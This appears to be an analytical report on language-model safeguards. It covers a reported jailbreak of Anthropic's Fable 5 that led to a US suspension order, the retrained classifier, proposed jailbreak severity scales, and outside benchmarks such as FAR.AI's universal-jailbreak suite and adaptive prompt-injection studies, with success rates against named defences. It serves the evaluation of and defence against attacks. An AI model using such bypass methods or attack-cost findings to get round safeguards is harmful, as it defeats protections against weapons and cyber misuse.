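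The Amazon researchers had meanwhile got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials met soon afterwards. The officials decided to restrict access, and President Trump approved.

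On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

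The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Fable 5 had been available for three days before its suspension, which lasted nearly three weeks.

### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was, and outside researchers disagreed about whether anyone had broken the safeguards. This was partly because a classifier can fail without an attacker gaining anything new.

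The classifiers seem to have failed in a small way. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. According to her account in CyberScoop, the researchers asked Fable 5 and two other Claude models to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers got it to cooperate in several steps. Anthropic officials told the administration that this did not demonstrate a flaw in the safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The company later called it a borderline case, in which the technique got the model to do routine defensive work that the safeguards block only as a precaution.

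That description fits the search for known vulnerabilities but fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 is supposed to block.

Anthropic had better evidence on whether the failure helped attackers. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Moussouris told Axios that the order seemed far out of proportion to what the researchers had found.

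These comparisons show that the reported outputs gave nobody a new ability, but not how far the technique could have gone. If a weak model can do every task in a test, the test can't show whether a jailbreak also gives access to abilities that only the strong model has. Applying the technique to the Firefox tasks, where the unguarded model was ten times as successful as Opus 4.8, would have been much more informative. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's distinctive abilities, but the comparisons it describes cover only the examples in the report.

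There was therefore some case for acting early. The government had learned of a way around the classifiers on a very capable model but did not know how much it would let through, and waiting for proof that the bypass was serious could have meant waiting until someone exploited it. But the order also took the model away from people who defend software, on evidence that did not show any dangerous use. A narrower measure, such as a deadline for testing the technique on harder tasks, might have shown how serious the bypass was with less disruption.

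The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote only that people had bypassed the restriction within days. Commenters on his post took this to mean Pliny's claim, and one doubted that it mattered much, since few users have Pliny's skill. All sides could accept Anthropic's narrower statement on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI's tests, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), later found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000.

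### The retrained classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. As a gate decision, this traded more false positives for fewer misses of one kind.

The 99% is evidence that the repair worked on the fault that prompted it, but it is very weak evidence about other techniques, because Anthropic trained the classifier to block this one. BlackBerry's repair of the Cylance detector raised the same problem. To learn whether Fable 5 had become harder to jailbreak in general, a tester would have to test both the old and the new classifier with techniques that the developers had not seen.

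The extra false positives suggest that the change affected more than the single technique. A classifier that flags more coding requests of every kind will probably also stop some jailbreaks that resemble Amazon's. But then part of the gain comes from a wider safety margin, which Anthropic could have added without understanding the attack any better.

Anthropic doesn't say how many trials the 99% is based on or how many false positives were added. Even a 1% success rate could be enough for someone who tries repeatedly, although Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. If a service handled ten million harmless coding requests a day, each 0.1 percentage point increase in the false positive rate would send 10,000 more of them to the weaker model.

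Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the repair added, because the researchers gave the same verdict on the version that the government had taken off the market.

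A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. For the tasks in Amazon's report, the fix may therefore have changed which Claude model does the work more than what a user can get. Its value depends on whether the bypass technique would have unlocked harder tasks, which the published comparisons did not settle.

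### A scale for severity

Nobody had set out in advance which kind of bypass would justify suspending a model. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave makes the related complaint that AI developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of those developers.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

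- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score requires output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
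- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public method gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work gets 0.

If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is easy to find and use. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for example when there is no quick fix or when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, but they may not lower it.

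Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to discover the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated at a high severity level. The same output from a jailbroken model today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

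This is sensible for deciding which reports to handle first, but it has a weakness as a condition for release, because the baseline includes other companies' models. If one developer releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models would be rated less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous. A release gate based on the scale would then become less strict without anyone deciding to change it.

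The draft would also have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour. If weaker public models could produce everything in Amazon's report, its capability gain was 0 and the incident was CJS-0. That may be the right answer, but one party to the dispute wrote the first draft of the rule. The result would be more convincing if the scorers had no stake in the model and measured the most a technique can unlock, not only what the first report contained.

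Another problem with adding the scores is that a technique that greatly helps experts with one target can get the same total as one that slightly helps them with many. The power to raise a level covers the obvious cases, but it brings back the judgement that the scale was supposed to replace.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among the system's criteria; these three closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The article compares the system to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities. A shared rating is harder for any one company to adjust in its own favor, and a release gate could use it directly, for instance by requiring a developer to suspend a model after any confirmed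 jailbreak above a stated level.

### Government testing before release

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier and wider access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Before a broad release, Anthropic is to give government testers the model and its safeguards, along with staff support and computing power. The company also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to hand over new safeguards for independent testing.

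Had this arrangement existed in June, CAISI could have examined the Amazon technique, or something like it, before the public had the model. But the promises cover only access, not what result would count as a failure or whether a failure would delay the release, so the tests are not a release gate. A developer may still treat a bad result as a veto, because the government has shown that it can stop a model by other means. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the relationship after the episode as a fragile truce. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

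### Later changes to the classifiers

Fable 5's biology classifier started with an even wider safety margin than its cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because finishing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a result, people who asked about their own lab results could get answers from a weaker model.

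On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The developers rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content with advice from outside experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Everyday health questions, teaching and much clinical work now usually reach Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

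A classifier can produce 85% fewer fallbacks by recognising harmless questions better or by becoming more lenient about everything, as ShieldGemma did with slurs. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. It does not give the miss rates before and after the change, which would distinguish the two explanations.

For biologists, Anthropic now checks the user instead of the request. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. This allows identical requests from different people to be treated differently, which no decision threshold can do, but it moves some of the risk to the vetting. An impostor who passes the check, or someone who steals a scientist's password, faces a weaker classifier.

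Anthropic has also changed the wording of its safety claims. For Fable 5, the company reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In the system card for its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The newer claim is more relevant because it covers harm as well as breadth, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, the next level down on Anthropic's scale.

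## Outside tests of language-model safeguards: fixed attacks, adapting attackers and cost

Each developer chooses its own attacks and its own definition of failure, so Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 are hard to compare with another company's claims about its own model. An outside organisation can avoid this problem by running the same attacks on every developer's models. FAR.AI took this approach in the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a test suite it published in July 2026 with results for four leading models.

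### The Minimal Standard

The suite starts from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI adapted them because developers tend to block exact prompts that circulate widely. Software combines the techniques into complete attacks, called variants. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so FAR.AI tested two samples: 1,000 variants that software drew at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer built by hand.

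Each variant is used to seek answers to harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. There are 72 requests per domain. Half openly state a harmful aim. The other half are technical requests that should have little legitimate use however they are worded, though the outside experts who reviewed them disagreed about some of those on chemistry and explosives.

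Running every variant on every request against four models would take more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI screens the variants first. It tests each variant on eight requests per domain and keeps those that succeed on at least four. It then tests the remaining variants on 24 new requests and keeps those that succeed on at least 12. FAR.AI runs the variants that pass both screens on all 72 requests, and counts a variant as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeds on at least 54, or 75%. The first screen loses few good attacks, since a variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it. A variant that works on 30% has about a 19% chance.

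Automated graders decide whether each attempt succeeded. When people checked 600 attempts, they found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those rates held throughout, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to score it at 75%, so the suite probably undercounts universal jailbreaks. Undercounting is less of a concern for the models that did well, because the checkers found no real successes in 200 attempts on earlier Claude and GPT models.

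| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | at least about $14,200 |

FAR.AI attacked each model through the developer's commercial interface, so the results reflect any separate classifiers as well as the model's own training. It ran the first screen of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting than the other two models, which should have made them easier to break.

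Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert's variants mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones. For the two weaker models, success rates by domain in the two samples had a correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use random variants to find a model's weakest domains, but will underestimate how weak they are.

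The totals combine domains with different results. In biology, random variants produced no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert's variants produced none for Grok 4.5 either, although ten of them had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, so a regression gate that tested only biology would have recorded an improvement that did not extend to the other domains.

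### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total FAR.AI spent on random variants divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be near copies of each other. FAR.AI therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend on average to find the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one works

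In this estimate, the attacker tries each variant on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. A correction raises the cost when the successful variants share most of their techniques. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. For Grok in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives the average spend per jailbreak found, which is $24, compared with $206 in the fuller estimate. The models ranked in the same order under every setting FAR.AI tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

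FAR.AI found no universal variants for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the rule of three to estimate that at most about 0.3% of possible variants are universal. Someone drawing variants at random would therefore need to test at least 333 on average to find a universal one. The $14,200 bound implies that testing each variant costs about $43.

This figure is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker with a tenth of the money would have about a 9% chance of finding a working one.

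The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI searched. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, because it found no attack that worked there either. A model that can barely withstand 1,000 random variants gets the same figure as one that no variant could break.

Several assumptions affect what the dollar figures mean for a real attacker:

- Prices: if a developer halved the price of using its model, the cost of jailbreaking it would also halve, with no change to the safeguards.
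- Skill: the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit but no particular expertise. Against Grok 4.5, FAR.AI found one universal jailbreak for every 16 random variants and one for every 1.3 of the expert's. The figures leave out the expert's wages, and someone without the toolkit might spend far more.
- Sharing: each attacker starts from nothing. In practice, once someone posts a working jailbreak, others can use it almost for free until the developer blocks it. If 100 people split the cost of a $14,200 search, each pays $142.
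- Detection: the formula has no term for closed accounts, though a developer that watches for repeated attacks might stop a search long before the 333rd variant.

A cost of $14,200 may discourage a casual attacker, but it is a small sum for an organised group.

### A minimum without adapting attackers

FAR.AI left out every method that revises its attack based on the target's responses, because these methods take too much computation to run across thousands of combinations of variant and request. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's attack had already got single harmful answers from Fable 5.

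FAR.AI calls the standard a minimum and does not treat a pass as proof of security. Passing shows only that a model withstood a sample of known techniques that other developers already block. A model that fails is still open to such techniques. The suite doesn't check whether the harmful answers are accurate. It also contains only harmful requests, so a release gate built on it needs a separate limit on false positives.

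### How much attackers gain by adapting

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) tested seven existing prompt-injection defences against five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. For each defence, it recorded the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates across the defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

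| Defence | How it works | Strongest fixed attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | Screens retrieved text with a classifier | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with those in a hidden second run | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Sandwiching | Puts reminders around retrieved text | 25.5% | 27.5% |
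| PromptGuard | Screens retrieved text with a classifier | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | Uses a hidden secret to detect injected instructions | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Spotlighting | Marks retrieved text as untrusted | 45.7% | 52.5% |

PIGuard would rank about 20 points ahead of sandwiching in a gate that used only the fixed attacks, even though sandwiching did better by more than 20 points under adaptive attack.

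The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40. The researchers chose those 40 mainly because a simple fixed attack had already worked on them against the undefended model. Some of the rise may therefore come from easier cases. Even with no defence, the highest success rate rose from 46.2% to 57.5%.

PIGuard's result is probably too large to explain this way. If only a quarter of the 420 cases were vulnerable, and all the successes of the strongest fixed attack fell among them, that attack would have succeeded on about 23% of the vulnerable cases, still less than half the adaptive rate. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would settle the question. Smaller differences in the last column mean little, since each case counts for 2.5 percentage points.

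The researchers used so few cases because adaptive attacks take so much computation. One of the six attacks can run the agent up to 200 times per case, which comes to as many as 8,000 runs for 40 cases and 84,000 for all 420. A fixed attack needs 420 runs for the full set. Counting runs avoids the problem of changing prices, but it leaves out the computation that three of the six adaptive attacks use to train their own attacker models.

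Larger models show a similar pattern. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 flagship models from five companies. Attack success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% when the attacker sent a single message, and from about 8% to 88% when the attacker could continue the conversation and adapt.

### Adaptive tests that score too low

An adaptive test can also give a lower success rate than a fixed one. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite prompt injections over six rounds, with each version's success rate as the only feedback. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%. But when the agent had no defence, the rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time and the fixed attack 58.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 34.7% and 50.4%.

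A real attacker who can adapt can do at least as well as the fixed attack, because he can always use it unchanged. Ma and colleagues wanted to measure what rewriting adds, so their program had to return new text even when the original worked better. A release gate should use the higher of the two success rates, since that is closer to what the attacker can achieve.

Attack success rates can also be low because the search for attacks was weak. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take instead of looking for suspicious text. Fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack designed to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, on one small model, and don't claim this shows that Progent is robust. They report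 that in 2025 other researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them.

Ma and colleagues point out that a score may also be low because the model resists the attack without a defence. The fixed attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any defence would look excellent on that model. A gate for a separate defence should therefore also test the model without it.

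It should also count the ordinary tasks the agent completes. With PIGuard, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 43.9% of tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 66.7%. The choice of tasks also affects the attack success rate. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified exactly what to do, but in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document asked for. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but a suite of only precise instructions would miss the problem.

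### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs both private benchmarks and public attack competitions. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

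These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's results, because one successful attempt is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak. A model could fail on 3% of attempts without any one technique working on most requests.

Gray Swan gets adaptive attacks from its competitions, which it relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In the November round, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

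Only 1,179 of the attackers, about one in four, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts. Still, the 2.8% success rate combines both groups, so a developer worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the success rate of the best participants.

Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* shows that the company also sells testing to the developers it ranks. This is a possible conflict of interest, although the company publishes its methods and a policy on independence.

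### A common standard for biology

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has proposed a way to make results on biological misuse comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, including that developers report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, standardise how they report the difficulty of bypassing a safeguard, and include false positive rates.

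False positives are a large problem for safeguards in biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* compared 61 routine research tasks with 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

GovAI also wants separate results for each way a developer offers a model. This would matter for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It wants developers to state in advance how they will tighten safeguards as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how they will respond to new findings. Vetted researchers could get less restricted access if the developer added other oversight.

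Results also need dates. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, and presents this as evidence that developers are adjusting their safeguards.

Most current tests cover only the model and its immediate safeguards. GovAI outlines a preliminary framework that would also cover access controls and monitoring after release, and combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attackers. These levels would be more useful for a release decision than a jailbreak rate, because a developer could judge, for example, that a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group.

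### Public standards and fitting to the test

The main argument for a public standard is that attackers can choose which model to attack. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so one company's strong safeguards do little good if another model of similar ability is easy to break. Many developers compare each model with its predecessor, which won't reveal this problem. Testing against a shared minimum would, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require that minimum when they buy AI systems.

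Public rankings may also persuade developers to spend more on safeguards. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker attributes the progress so far more to effort and investment than to smarter models. Developers seem to care about outside scores. About five weeks after FAR.AI ranked Grok 4.5 as the easiest to break of the four models it ranked, xAI announced in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that Grok 4.6 had the best results on LatchBio's benchmark. That benchmark tests whether a model recognises disguised hazards, so the result doesn't show that xAI fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found.

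Developers may fit their safeguards to the published test. FAR.AI's method can generate millions of variants, and FAR.AI suggests using them to develop safeguards. It also gave developers an unredacted version of its findings before publication. A developer who trains on this material will get a better score, and part of the gain will be real, because attackers do use these techniques. But the score will be weaker evidence of how well the safeguards resist techniques outside the 67 in the test.

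Keeping some of the test secret reduces this problem. FAR.AI held back some attacks and plans to revise the standard, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with its own adversarial test, and rewards answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that the requests are fair and the grading is accurate, so testers need to publish enough examples for others to judge the method.

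Fitting a model to a public list of attacks weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If the model still fails after its developer has had months to prepare for the list, that is a good reason to hold the release. A model that passes should then face attackers who adapt and use techniques its developer hasn't seen. Testers can save their more expensive adaptive attacks for these models.
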